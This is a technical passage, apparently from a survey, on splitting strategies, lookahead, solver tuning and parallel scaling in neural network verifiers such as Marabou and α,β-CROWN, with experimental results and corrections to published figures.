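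Polarity measures how balanced a split is but not how much it achieves. The previous section described a neuron that fed into the output with a weight of only 0.001. If its bounds were −2 and 2, its polarity would be 0, the best possible score, although splitting on it would achieve almost nothing. Wu and colleagues partly guard against this by considering only the first 5% of the unstable neurons, counted from the input side. More neurons depend on an early neuron than on a late one, so fixing its phase is more likely to tighten other bounds. In a network with six layers of 50 neurons, all unstable, the candidates would be 15 neurons in the first layer.

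Polarity also decides which half to try first, a rule that Wu and colleagues call the direction heuristic. The solver tries the active half first if the polarity is positive and the inactive half first if it is negative, because the half with the wider range is more likely to contain a counterexample. For the neuron with bounds of −2 and 1, it tries the inactive half first.

Reluplex uses the same rule for repairs. If this neuron has a weighted sum of −1 and an output of 1, the solver sets the output to 0, as for an inactive neuron, and leaves the weighted sum alone. These repairs matter because, with eight workers and eight initial subproblems, all the subproblems start at once and their order makes no difference. The direction heuristic can therefore affect only the subproblems that the workers create later and the choices that Reluplex makes inside each call, including these repairs.

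### Iterative propagation

Some neurons have no balanced split, and Wu and colleagues try to remove them before the main search with a preprocessing step called iterative propagation. It goes through the unstable neurons one by one, temporarily fixes each to the phase with the narrower range, and runs the solver on the resulting query for up to two seconds. If the solver proves the query unsatisfiable, the neuron must have the other phase, and the verifier fixes it permanently. If the solver runs out of time, the neuron stays unstable. The method repeats this pass until no more neurons are fixed, because the new constraints from each pass may make other phases easier to refute.

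For example, suppose the verifier must prove that y never exceeds 2.5 in the small network from the first section. It first tests the case where h₁ is inactive. Then y equals h₂, which is at most 2, so any counterexample must have h₁ active. Next it tests the case where h₂ is inactive. Then y equals x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2, so h₂ must be active too. With both neurons active, y equals 2x₁, which is at most 2, so the property holds. The verifier has checked the same three cases as branch and bound did, without creating any subproblems for a queue.

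On larger networks, many tests fail, wasting the time spent on them. The tests within a pass are independent, so they can easily run in parallel. Testing 300 neurons for up to two seconds each takes at most 600 seconds of CPU time per pass, or 75 seconds of wall-clock time on eight cores. Wu and colleagues say that lookahead partly inspired the method, but the method uses its trial runs to shrink the query, not to choose a split.

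### The experiment on 680 queries

The queries came from three applications. The 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, give turning advice to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions. Wu and colleagues checked four safety properties on each network, which made 180 queries. Two TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway from a camera image. One has 2,048 inputs and 128 neurons, and the other has 128 inputs and 176 neurons. Wu and colleagues used 200 queries to check whether small changes to the pixels could shift the estimate by 3 or 9 metres. Three networks recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and each has 784 inputs and between 100 and 400 neurons. Another 300 queries checked whether small changes could make one of these networks classify an image as a particular wrong digit.

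Each query had a wall-clock limit of one hour. The sequential version of Marabou ran on one core with 8 GB of memory, and every other configuration, including Neurify, ran on eight cores with 64 GB. The table gives the number of queries each configuration solved, as satisfiable + unsatisfiable. The hybrid splits on inputs for collision avoidance and on phases for the image networks. Wu and colleagues assembled the plain hybrid's results from the two runs above it rather than running it separately.

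| Configuration | Collision avoidance (180) | Taxiing (200) | Digits (300) | All (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, 1 core | 40 + 101 | 34 + 141 | 11 + 140 | 467 |
| Input splitting | 45 + 130 | 34 + 110 | 19 + 78 | 416 |
| Phase splitting | 45 + 125 | 34 + 147 | 22 + 181 | 554 |
| Hybrid | 45 + 130 | 34 + 147 | 22 + 181 | 559 |
| Hybrid, direction heuristic | 45 + 131 | 34 + 147 | 26 + 183 | 566 |
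| Hybrid, iterative propagation | 45 + 130 | 34 + 149 | 20 + 184 | 562 |
| Hybrid, both | 45 + 131 | 35 + 149 | 29 + 185 | 574 |
| Neurify | 39 + 133 | 35 + 146 | 27 + 153 | 533 |

On the digits, eight cores with input splitting solved 97 queries, while one core without splitting solved 151. The whole loss was on unsatisfiable queries, where the number of proofs fell from 140 to 78. On satisfiable queries, input splitting found 19 counterexamples and the sequential solver found 11. The taxiing queries show a similar pattern, with input splitting finding the same number of counterexamples as the sequential solver but 31 fewer proofs.

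The theory predicts this for void splits, which slow down proofs more than searches for counterexamples. Under Split-and-Conquer, the work they add grows quickly, because each timeout splits a subproblem into four but raises the time limit by only half.

The smallest digit network has 100 neurons and therefore a first budget of 10 seconds. If splitting never made a query easier, eight cores would fail to finish within an hour a query that one core could refute in 40 seconds. The first 8 calls would time out after 10 seconds each, the next 32 after 15 seconds, the next 128 after 22.5 and the next 512 after about 34. These calls would use 20,720 of the 28,800 core-seconds available in the hour. The next round would have 2,048 subproblems that each need 40 seconds, or about 82,000 core-seconds in total. Real input splits were not quite this bad, since the method still proved 78 of the digit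 queries.

Input splitting and phase splitting are the most directly comparable strategies in the table because they had the same number of cores, memory and time limit. Phase splitting solved 138 more queries overall, but on the five-input networks it solved 170 and input splitting solved 175. The advantage of phase splitting is therefore specific to networks with many inputs, which is consistent with the arithmetic on the 784-pixel images.

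The taxiing queries may also show a superlinear speedup. The sequential solver found 34 counterexamples in 4,591 seconds in total, and phase splitting found 34 in 433 seconds. If these were the same 34 queries, the wall-clock speedup was 10.6 on eight cores, so phase splitting must have led the search to counterexamples sooner, in addition to supplying more workers. Input splitting took 1,815 seconds to find 34, a speedup of only 2.5.

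The direction heuristic and iterative propagation had much smaller effects. Compared with the hybrid, the direction heuristic added seven queries, iterative propagation added three and the two together added 15. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other. They were surprised that the direction heuristic also helped with proofs, and suggest that different repairs lead Reluplex to split on neurons in a better order.

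These differences are small for 680 queries, and Wu and colleagues report a single result for each configuration. On the satisfiable digit queries, for example, iterative propagation lost two counterexamples without the direction heuristic but gained three with it. The techniques may really interact, or the changes in search order may have been lucky in one case and unlucky in the other. The 138-query gap between input and phase splitting is far too large to explain by luck.

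Neurify solved 41 fewer queries than the best Marabou configuration, but it averaged 44 seconds on those it did solve, against 299 for Marabou. On the collision-avoidance networks, it completed 133 proofs in 1,438 seconds, whereas Marabou needed 53,717 seconds for 131. Neurify splits the input region quickly and often, which suits these five-input networks. Wu and colleagues found that it solved very few more queries after 1,500 seconds, possibly because the number of regions grows exponentially. Marabou's lead therefore depends partly on the one-hour limit, and a user who could wait only a few minutes might have preferred Neurify.

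### How long to spend on iterative propagation

Iterative propagation delays the main search, so it can slow down easy queries. In the experiment above, the hybrid with both techniques solved fewer queries than the version without iterative propagation at short time limits and overtook it only after about 500 seconds.

Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off on 120 queries, 40 from each application, using 32 cores and varying the time limit for each neuron's test. As the limit increased, the average share of neurons fixed by iterative propagation rose from 14.1% to 18.7%, and the main search took less time. But once the limit exceeded eight seconds per neuron, iterative propagation no longer reduced the total time, because the longer tests took as much time as they saved.

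Each of the 14 additional fixed neurons halves the number of possible phase combinations, but the verifier would have needed little time to rule out most of the eliminated combinations. Iterative propagation fixes a neuron only when the solver can refute one of its phases within seconds, and the main search could have refuted that phase just as quickly by splitting on the neuron. Fixing the neuron beforehand helps because the search doesn't have to refute the same phase again in many different branches.

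The measurement covers only the queries that all the settings solved, so it leaves out any that only some settings solved. It also used four times as many cores as the main experiment. The tests spread almost perfectly over many cores, and the main search may not, so a machine with fewer cores would spend a larger share of its time on preprocessing. Shorter tests may therefore work better with fewer cores, and the main experiment used only two seconds per neuron.

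### What the comparison with one core leaves open

The increase from 467 queries solved on one core to 574 on eight reflects several changes, so it does not isolate the effect of parallelism. The parallel runs had eight times as much CPU time available for each query. Counting each unsolved query as a full hour, the sequential solver ran for about 263 hours on one core, while the best parallel configuration ran for about 154 hours on eight cores, or 1,230 core-hours. By this rough measure, the parallel solver was 1.7 times as fast in wall-clock time but used almost five times as much CPU time. The one-hour limit cuts off the longest runs in both cases, so the true speedup could be quite different.

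Results were better on the collision-avoidance queries, where input splitting reduced the total on the same measure from 60 hours to 20, a wall-clock speedup of 3 on eight cores. The speedup may not come entirely from the splitting. For networks with at most ten inputs, Wu and colleagues turned on tighter bound propagation and had Reluplex split after one repair of a neuron instead of 20. They list both changes among the settings of the parallel configurations. If the sequential solver ran without them, some of its 34-query deficit is not due to parallel search.

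The gain of 87 queries from phase splitting could come from extra CPU time, from better splits than Reluplex chooses by itself, or from both. Two further experiments would have separated these causes. A sequential run with an eight-hour limit would have shown how many queries the extra CPU time alone could solve. Running the Split-and-Conquer subproblems one after another on a single core would have shown whether the splits made the queries easier in total. The input-splitting results do rule out the possibility that any division of the work over eight cores would have done as well.

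Memory is a less serious concern. The parallel runs had 64 GB and the sequential runs had 8 GB, but this is the same amount per core. In later tests on other queries, an early version of Marabou had a median peak memory use of 604 MB, so 8 GB was probably enough for most sequential runs.

The tuning could also have favored the new methods. Wu and colleagues chose the parameters on a subset of the benchmarks, and all the results come from the same three applications. Different budgets might have helped input splitting on the image networks, for example by making it split less often. They could hardly have reversed the result, because even a perfectly tuned schedule cannot gain much from subproblems that are as hard as the original problem.

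### The same ideas in later versions of Marabou

The 2020 numbers are for an older Marabou, which its developers have since largely rebuilt. Their main change was replacing Reluplex with DeepSoI. At each point in the search, DeepSoI adds up how far the neurons are from obeying the ReLU rule and tries to reduce this total with phase changes chosen partly at random. If the total reaches zero, it has found a counterexample.

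*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) tests DeepSoI on 990 queries, using one thread and one hour of CPU time for each. The networks had between 512 and 5,196 neurons, compared with 100 to 400 in the 2020 experiments. With polarity choosing the splits, a solver that relied on plain linear programming solved 463 queries and DeepSoI solved 711. Replacing polarity with pseudo-impact raised DeepSoI's total to 730, a much smaller gain than the change of solver gave. Pseudo-impact splits on the neuron whose phase changes have recently moved the sum of infeasibilities most, so unlike polarity it takes some account of a split's effect. Polarity still did better on one of the digit networks, solving 36 queries to pseudo-impact's 31.

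The rebuilt verifier, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), keeps Split-and-Conquer as one of two parallel modes. The other is a portfolio in which the workers all work on the same query with different random seeds. By default, the verifier now splits on inputs only if the network has at most ten, which is consistent with the 2020 results. Iterative propagation is now one of seven methods for tightening bounds, and the default is a method that propagates linear expressions and needs less computation.

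In a single-core comparison on 745 queries, the new version of Marabou was at least twice as fast as an early one on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. So on about a third of the queries, improving the sequential solver gave a larger speedup than eight cores would have, even if splitting had divided the work perfectly evenly without changing the total.

Marabou's results in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, are weaker evidence about the parallel mode, because nobody ran the same version without it. The team also did not rely on it every year. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), Marabou ran a portfolio in which some cores used the commercial optimiser Gurobi and the others an early form of the new procedure.

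Marabou came second in the 2023 competition, using Split-and-Conquer on a 64-thread machine without a GPU (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). It solved 594 queries, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 721 on a GPU. Marabou's developers attribute the gap chiefly to larger networks and planned to add GPU support. The same version came third the next year (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Marabou did not take part in 2025 or 2026. By 2026, all of the top eight verifiers ran on GPU machines (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

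Verifiers still choose between splitting on inputs and splitting on neurons, although Marabou has lost its place in the rankings. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT's developers say that it splits on inputs for smaller networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks. CORA splits on both at once. Polarity now has a smaller role. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, use a closely related score in Marabou to pick ten candidate neurons, then try splitting on each before choosing one.

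## Experiments on choosing splits and solver settings

In the 2020 Marabou experiments, eight cores with poorly chosen splits did worse than one core that did not split. Later researchers tested these choices separately by running the same verifier on the same hardware and changing only which neuron it split on or which settings it used for the subproblems. Extra cores can't explain a speedup in such a test, but it could come from either a smaller search tree or a lucky search order. The two are easy to confuse on queries that have a counterexample.

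### Trying splits before choosing one

The polarity rule scores a neuron using only the bounds the verifier already has. BaBSR, the default rule in many verifiers, also uses a quick formula to estimate how much splitting each neuron would tighten the output bound. The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues tries a split before choosing it, which neither of these rules does.

The verifier fixes the first candidate neuron on a shortlist as active and propagates bounds. It then picks a second neuron with its usual rule, splits on it and propagates bounds again. It repeats this with the candidate inactive, combines the scores of the four resulting subproblems into one, restores its earlier state and moves on to the next candidate. Finally, it splits on the candidate with the best combined score.

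In Marabou, the shortlist has ten neurons. Each needs six rounds of bound propagation, two after the first split and four after the second, so one decision takes 60 rounds. Davis and colleagues therefore use lookahead only on the top five levels of the search tree, which contain at most 31 decisions, and then return to the usual rule. Careful choices matter most at the top because a useless split there doubles all the work below it.

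Marabou scores a split by counting stable neurons. If the split fixes the phases of *a* other neurons in one half and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that fixes nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8, while one that fixes five in each half scores 25/11, or about 2.3. For two levels of splits, Marabou applies the formula to each pair of subproblems and then to the two results.

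The score is always lower than the smaller of the two counts. A split that fixes 100 neurons on one side and one on the other scores 0.98, while a split that fixes three on each side scores 1.29. The score penalizes imbalance much more harshly than rs + r + s, the SAT cubing score from the first section. This suits unsatisfiable queries, which need both halves solved.

The shortlist comes from the ratio of a neuron's two bounds, a measure related to polarity. The published formula, max(u/l, l/u) for bounds l and u, is negative for every unstable neuron and highest for those with the most lopsided bounds, which are the worst candidates for splitting. Davis and colleagues probably left out an absolute value.

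Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard rule in the GPU verifier α,β-CROWN, is a special case of the same algorithm. At every decision, it shortlists candidates with BaBSR and tries one level of splits for each instead of two. When Davis and colleagues added lookahead to α,β-CROWN, they used 15 candidates and two levels for the first five rounds of branching and FSB after that. They scored each candidate by adding the immediate improvement in the bounds to half the value of the balance formula for the improvements one level down. The experiment in α,β-CROWN thus compares two levels of trial splits with one, whereas Marabou's usual rules make no trial splits.

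### What lookahead gained

Each Marabou query ran on four CPU cores with a 30-minute limit. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved with two usual splitting rules, BaBSR and pseudo-impact, each with and without lookahead.

| Query set | BaBSR | BaBSR + lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact + lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns (235) | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| Computer systems (120) | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
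| Digits, four networks (2,000) | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

Davis and colleagues' headline result, "up to 57% more solved instances", refers to the increase from 30 to 47. Over all 2,355 queries, lookahead raised the total solved by 3% with BaBSR and by 2% with pseudo-impact. Its overhead hurts most on easy queries. One easy query went from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, with 2.17 seconds spent on trial splits. A hard query from the computer-systems set fell from 538 seconds to 66. Trial splits took seven of the 66 seconds, so the remaining search took about a ninth as long as the search without lookahead.

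The increase from 30 to 47 solved queries is weaker evidence of better splits than it looks. An activation-pattern query asks whether a given set of active and inactive neurons guarantees a particular classification, and Wu and colleagues had already found counterexamples for 230 of these 235 queries. Nearly all the extra solved queries must therefore be counterexamples found sooner, and search order matters most for finding counterexamples. The solving times support this. With lookahead, solved queries took 3.7 seconds on average, against a limit of 1,800, so Marabou usually either found a counterexample almost at once or failed to find one.

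Davis and colleagues also varied the number of levels on which they used lookahead. (They call this number "depth", but a setting of five reproduces their main result, which used lookahead on five levels.) Marabou solved 36 activation-pattern queries with one, four, six or eight levels, 47 with five, and 45 with ten. Luck would explain this pattern, but a steady improvement in split quality would not. The gain of at least six queries over BaBSR, which every setting achieved, therefore looks more dependable than the gain of 17 in the main result.

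The α,β-CROWN results are less dramatic but easier to trust, because Davis and colleagues report unsatisfiable queries that needed branching separately, so luck in finding a counterexample doesn't affect them. On six image networks, lookahead made these queries 15% to 24% faster on average than FSB, while the number solved rose only from 411 to 413. The published speedups for the last four networks are in the wrong order, but they fit the published times when reversed. The remaining discrepancies are on the two networks where lookahead solved one more query on each, and they would disappear if the percentages covered only queries that both methods solved.

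Most of the gain came from the first decision. On one network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the average time was 19.1 seconds with FSB, 16.2 with one round of lookahead, 15.1 with five rounds and 15.0 with ten.

### Lemmas from trial splits

A trial split can also prove something that holds whichever neuron the verifier finally chooses to split. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron outputs max(0, x), and a later neuron has the weighted sum max(0, x) − x/2 + 0.1. Straight-line bounds with a lower slope of 0 or 1 put that sum between −0.4 and 0.6, so the later neuron appears unstable. A trial split on the first neuron gives tighter bounds. If the first neuron is inactive, x is at most 0 and the sum is −x/2 + 0.1. If it is active, x is at least 0 and the sum is x/2 + 0.1. The sum is at least 0.1 in both cases, so the later neuron is always active and never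 needs a split.

The general rule is to take the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds. In at least one comparison in Marabou, the whole benefit of lookahead came from these lemmas. On the computer-systems queries, BaBSR averaged 127 seconds alone, 115 with lookahead, and 148 with lookahead but without the lemmas. All three configurations solved 80 queries. Without the lemmas, the trial splits took more time than the better choices of split saved.

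Davis and colleagues left the lemmas out of α,β-CROWN because they considered them unsound there, but the lemmas need only valid bounds in each half, which CROWN supplies. Their concern was that the verifier's bound propagation, CROWN or α-CROWN, adapts each neuron's lower line to that neuron's bounds, so tighter bounds on an early neuron can produce looser bounds on a later one. Those looser bounds are still valid. For example, if the old lower bound is −0.3 and the two halves give −0.5 and 0.2, the combined bound is −0.5, and the verifier can keep −0.3 instead. If both halves give a positive lower bound, the neuron is active in both.

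Davis and Wu (2026), two of the same researchers, dropped the restriction in a follow-up, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*. They use trial splits only to derive lemmas, in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and prove that any valid bounding method is enough. Their procedure fixes every unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, with one fast round of bounding each time. If a phase leads to a contradiction, the verifier fixes the neuron in the other phase, as in Marabou's iterative propagation. If fixing one neuron's phase determines another's, the verifier records the implication. For example, if two neurons have weighted sums x₁ and x₁ − x₂, and x₂ is never negative, then the second neuron is inactive whenever the first one is.

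These implications are clauses over neuron phases, so an ordinary SAT solver can process them. Before bounding a subproblem, the verifier checks its phases against the clauses and discards it if they conflict. It repeats the trial splits when the search has permanently fixed new neurons. It also uses the implications to shorten learned clauses, which both verifiers already extract from closed subproblems. For example, if a learned clause rules out a combination of four phases and the first phase forces the second, the second can be dropped, and the shorter clause rules out more subproblems.

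In Marabou, with 20 minutes and four cores for each query, the method increased the number of proofs on all three query sets: from 99 to 124 on collision avoidance, from 102 to 137 on digits and from 242 to 266 on language-processing networks. On the language networks, however, Marabou found fewer counterexamples, 575 instead of 596, which Davis and Wu attribute to a changed search order. In α,β-CROWN, the number of proofs rose only from 405 to 414 on 800 queries. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average number of subproblems fell by 71%, but the average time on a GPU fell by only 10%.

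Davis and Wu do not switch the parts off one at a time, so their results do not show how much each contributes. In Marabou, the check against the clauses closed only about 1% of the subproblems it examined, while the shortening step succeeded on over 90% of the learned clauses it was tried on. But closing one subproblem near the root can avoid thousands below it, so these success rates are a poor guide to the time saved.

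### Cheaper branching rules for comparison

Lookahead uses computation to predict the effect of a split. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) try to get the same information from the failed proof. When bound propagation cannot prove a property, it still gives a linear lower bound on the safety margin. The input that minimises this bound is a corner of the input region, with each coordinate at its lower end if its coefficient is positive and at its upper end if the coefficient is negative. If the real network violates the property there, the search is over. Otherwise the point shows where the bounds are too loose.

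They give an example with two neurons that affect the output equally. Neuron A has bounds of −2 and 18, and neuron B has bounds of −4 and 4. A rule that picks the widest range would split on A. Suppose that at the failing point A's weighted sum is 8 and B's is 0. The straight line above A's output is at 9 there, 1 too high, while the line above B's output is at 2 when the true output is 0. Splitting on B removes twice as much error. The gap-based rule multiplies each neuron's gap by its influence on the bound and splits on the neuron with the highest product.

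The rule counts only gaps under the upper line, because α,β-CROWN already optimises the lower line's slope. On one CIFAR-10 network, counting both kinds of gap raised the average number of branches from 578 to 43,855 on queries that both versions solved.

Li and colleagues report mixed results against other rules. On average, their rule needed fewer branches than BaBSR on two of four image networks and more on the other two. FSB needed the fewest on all four and had the lowest average time on three. The most striking drop in the average, from 1,699 branches with BaBSR to 8 on a deep CIFAR-10 network, comes from a few queries, since the medians were 1 and 0. One level of lookahead, as in FSB, is thus still hard to beat, even though it takes more work per decision.

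Another way to avoid trial splits is to learn from earlier queries. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a branching rule for Marabou. They first trained the rule to imitate existing ones, then had it learn from its own splits, with a penalty for each split in proportion to the size of the search tree below it. Training took about two hours and used 5% of the queries. On the standard collision-avoidance queries, with one CPU and a one-hour limit, the learned rule solved 147 of 170, against 145 for BaBSR and 143 for polarity. Its average time was 693 seconds, 10% below polarity's. Including the two hours of training would reduce that difference to about 5%.

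On 2,970 other queries about one of the same networks, the saving over polarity was 6%. These gains are modest, and the test's design may have limited them. For a fair comparison, Swisa and Katz made every rule use pseudo-impact for the first three levels of splits, so the learned rule never made the early decisions, which give lookahead most of its benefit.

### Tuning a solver on pieces of the query

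The branching rule is only one of a solver's settings, and the best settings vary from query to query. People usually tune a solver in advance on similar problems, which is impossible if there are none. In *Cubing for Tuning*, Wu and colleagues tune the solver on the query itself. Their method, TACO, extends cube-and-conquer. It splits the query into thousands of cubes, finds settings that work well on a few dozen of them, and solves the rest with those settings.

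The training cubes must be moderately hard, because every setting solves an easy cube quickly and repeated runs on a very hard one take too long. TACO therefore picks cubes at random and runs each with randomly chosen settings and a small budget, which is 50 splits for Marabou. If the solver finds a counterexample, the whole query is finished. If it refutes the cube in fewer than 10 splits, TACO discards the cube as closed, and if it takes between 10 and 50, TACO keeps the cube for tuning. TACO sets aside cubes that exceed the budget and splits them again only if it runs out of fresh ones. It stops collecting when it has 30 tuning cubes.

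This process could go on forever if splitting a hard cube kept producing cubes that were just as hard. Wu and colleagues prove that it terminates when every new cube fixes at least one more neuron. They point out that input splitting has the same guarantee if it includes an occasional split on a neuron.

TACO tunes parameters by Markov-chain sampling. Starting from good settings, it repeatedly changes one or two parameters at random and reruns the tuning cubes. If the total number of splits falls, it keeps the change. If the total rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a constant. With β = 0.01, it would keep a change that adds 100 splits with probability 0.37. Keeping some bad changes lets the search move away from settings that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

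TACO then validates the result on 15 new and harder cubes, each needing 50 to 100 splits. If the new settings beat the defaults there, TACO uses them for all remaining cubes. Otherwise, it runs each cube with the new settings up to a limit and then falls back on the defaults. This test favours the new settings, because it only includes cubes that they could solve within the budget. But it can still catch bad settings. In one experiment on a SAT formula, Wu and colleagues tuned on a single cube with ten random seeds. Two of the seeds produced settings that made the solver much slower on the rest of the formula, and validation rejected both.

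For SAT solving, TACO tuned nine parameters of the solver Kissat, with 349 possible combinations, and measured conflicts instead of splits. On 24 hard formulas with 24 cores, it took less wall-clock time than plain cube-and-conquer on 23, and more than 15% less on 12 of those. The solving time for the multiplier circuit formula from the first section fell from 243 seconds to 142. TACO had switched off two features, which made Kissat branch on variables in the order of the original file. Switching off only the first made the solver more than five times slower, and switching off only the second cut the time by about 15%, so someone adjusting one parameter at a time could easily have missed the combination.

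Settings that are better on average do not always shorten the solving time. On a formula that no solver had solved in recent competitions, tuning cut the total number of conflicts by 29% but raised the solving time from 1,390 seconds to 1,963. The slowest subproblem again determined the wall-clock time. One cube took over 1,000 seconds with the new settings and under 300 with the old ones, and Wu and colleagues suspect that a worker reached it late.

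### A better search order without tuning

For network verification, Wu and colleagues ran Marabou on eight cores with a one-hour limit per query. Tuning could choose from only 12 combinations of settings, made up of four frequencies of splitting on neurons rather than inputs and three branching heuristics. On the 235 activation-pattern queries, plain cube-and-conquer with 4,096 cubes solved 163 and TACO solved 216. Tuning did not contribute to this gain, because TACO did not adopt new settings on any query.

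The gain came from the collection phase. In plain cube-and-conquer, each of the seven workers runs its cube to the end before starting another, so all seven can spend the hour on hard cubes that contain no counterexample. TACO tries each cube for at most 50 splits and moves on, which amounts to a breadth-first search with limited effort per cube. On one query, plain cube-and-conquer found a counterexample after 3,006 seconds and TACO after 0.8. On another, plain cube-and-conquer took 1.1 seconds and TACO 177. Like restart cutoffs in the theory of heavy-tailed searches, the short budgets limit the time lost to a bad start. Marabou's own Split-and-Conquer mode, which also gives its subproblems short time budgets, solved a different set of 216 queries.

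Runs on a single core confirm that parallel hardware was not essential. Wu and colleagues allowed four hours for each query, and one-core TACO solved 209 queries while Marabou's ordinary sequential mode solved 113. TACO's breadth-first search on one core thus solved more queries than eight cores running each cube to the end, with half as much CPU time available. Search order can also make a large difference on a single query. One labelled CLS0_ID41 took the sequential mode 3,724 seconds, plain cube-and-conquer 360 and TACO 16. The easy query on which lookahead took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22 has the same label.

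The published totals for this experiment need correcting. Wu and colleagues report a total solving time of 1,206,538 seconds for plain cube-and-conquer on these queries, which is impossible as wall-clock time. With a one-hour limit, all 235 queries can take at most 846,000 seconds, and the 163 solved ones at most 587,000. The extended version of the paper lists the time for each query, and adding up the solved ones gives much smaller totals than the published ones for two of the three methods.

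| Method | Solved | Published total (s) | Sum of listed wall-clock times (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cube-and-conquer | 163 | 1,206,538 | about 150,000 |
| Split-and-Conquer | 216 | 420,312 | about 52,000 |
| TACO | 216 | 33,606 | about 33,600 |

The first two published totals are about eight times the wall-clock sums, so they are apparently CPU time on eight cores, while TACO's total is wall-clock time. In wall-clock time, TACO was about 1.5 times as fast as Split-and-Conquer on the queries each solved, whereas the published totals give a ratio of 12.5. This difference doesn't affect the numbers of solved queries.

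### New settings for the robot-navigation queries

Tuning did make a difference on the other set, which contains 259 queries about whether a robot's navigation network can send the robot round in an endless loop. Plain cube-and-conquer and TACO both solved every query, and TACO adopted new settings for 53 of them. Wu and colleagues report that the total time for these 53 fell 44%, from 46,761 seconds to 26,161. Those totals also appear to be CPU time. The listed wall-clock times for the same queries fall 34%, from about 6,290 seconds to 4,130.

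TACO saved time overall, but 32 of the 53 queries took longer with it, mostly because plain cube-and-conquer needed only a minute or less and the learning phase alone took 15 to 20 seconds. The savings come from the long queries. Three queries about one network fell from 1,609 seconds in total to 384, which accounts for more than half of the net saving. Like lookahead, tuning on the query itself therefore suits problems that would otherwise run for several minutes.

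The listed results also contradict each other on two queries, one of which is among those three. For both, Split-and-Conquer reported a counterexample, while plain cube-and-conquer, TACO and both one-core runs reported a proof. At least one answer must be wrong in each case. Running the network on the reported counterexamples would show whether they are real, but Wu and colleagues do not discuss the disagreement.

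All 53 new settings made Marabou split on inputs less often, and 45 of them turned input splitting off. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, input splitting solved more of the queries with five inputs. The navigation networks have at most 20 inputs, which Wu and colleagues also count as few. But for most of the 259 queries, TACO kept the default, which splits mainly on inputs, so the number of inputs alone does not determine which kind of split is better.

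## Scaling experiments on cloud workers and GPUs

Lookahead and tuning make a verifier faster on fixed hardware. Scaling experiments instead keep the method nearly fixed and add hardware, either hundreds of cloud workers or a GPU that bounds many subproblems at once. If each additional level of splitting doubles the number of open subproblems, 1,000 workers can search only about eight levels deeper than four workers in the same time.

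### Marabou on up to 1,000 cloud workers

Marabou's Split-and-Conquer mode runs on one machine, so it cannot use more workers than the machine has hardware threads. To use more workers, Wu and colleagues rebuilt it in 2020 as gg-Marabou, which runs on gg, a platform that runs a computation as a graph of small tasks. Each task is a program that reads and writes files, and it can output either a result or more tasks to add to the graph. In gg-Marabou, a task runs the solver on one subproblem with a time limit. If the solver finishes in time, the task returns the answer; otherwise, it splits the subproblem and returns the pieces as new tasks.

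The tasks can run as processes on one computer or on AWS Lambda, a cloud service that runs many small programs at once. Wu and colleagues used 4 to 16 workers on a single machine and 4 to 1,000 on Lambda, and compared both with the ordinary multithreaded version. All three took about the same time with equal numbers of workers, so gg and the cloud network added little overhead.

The test used five unsatisfiable collision-avoidance queries, chosen from the hardest that the ordinary version could prove in under two hours on four cores. The first time budget was 5 seconds, and each timeout raised it by half. Wu and colleagues ran each query three times on Lambda and took the median because network delays vary.

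They also made the number of pieces per timeout depend on the number of workers, p:

N = 2^⌊(5 + log₂ p)/3⌋

This gives 4 pieces with 4 workers, 8 with 16 workers and 16 with 1,000. Splitting into more pieces reaches small subproblems in fewer rounds. For example, halving a subproblem 12 times takes six timeouts totaling 104 seconds when N is 4, but only three totaling 24 seconds when N is 16. But some subproblems would have closed after fewer halvings, and only a large pool of workers can easily absorb the work wasted on the extra pieces.

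Each doubling of the number of workers cut the mean wall-clock time by about the same factor, up to more than a hundred workers. Further doublings had less effect, but by then the runs took only a few minutes.

The choice of queries explains much of the flattening. Two hours on four cores is eight hours of CPU time, which 1,000 workers could finish in 29 seconds if they shared it perfectly. Marabou cannot share it perfectly because a branch has to go through its timeouts one after another. Three timeouts in a row take 24 seconds and seven take 161, however many workers are idle. A thousand workers would be most useful on harder queries, which would keep more of them busy, but the two-hour rule excludes these. In the main 2020 experiment, for example, input splitting on eight cores left five of the 180 collision-avoidance queries unsolved after an hour, which is also eight hours of CPU time.

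The scaling is probably not due to luck, because the workers have to solve every subproblem of an unsatisfiable query. But N rose with the number of workers, so the curve does not isolate the effect of the added hardware. The curve also starts at four workers already running Split-and-Conquer, so it does not show how much faster a hundred workers are than one solver on the unsplit query.

This experiment used only input splitting, for which networks with five inputs are the most favourable case. On networks with many inputs, such as the digit classifiers, ten halvings may leave each of the 1,024 pieces as hard as the original query, in which case 1,024 workers would only match a single solver. Phase splitting might scale better on such networks, but Wu and colleagues did not test it in the cloud.

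### Bounding many subproblems in one batch

A GPU applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. This suits branch and bound because the subproblems of a query share the network's weights and differ only in their input ranges or the limits and phases of their neurons. A verifier can therefore stack the subproblems and bound them all with the same matrix multiplications.

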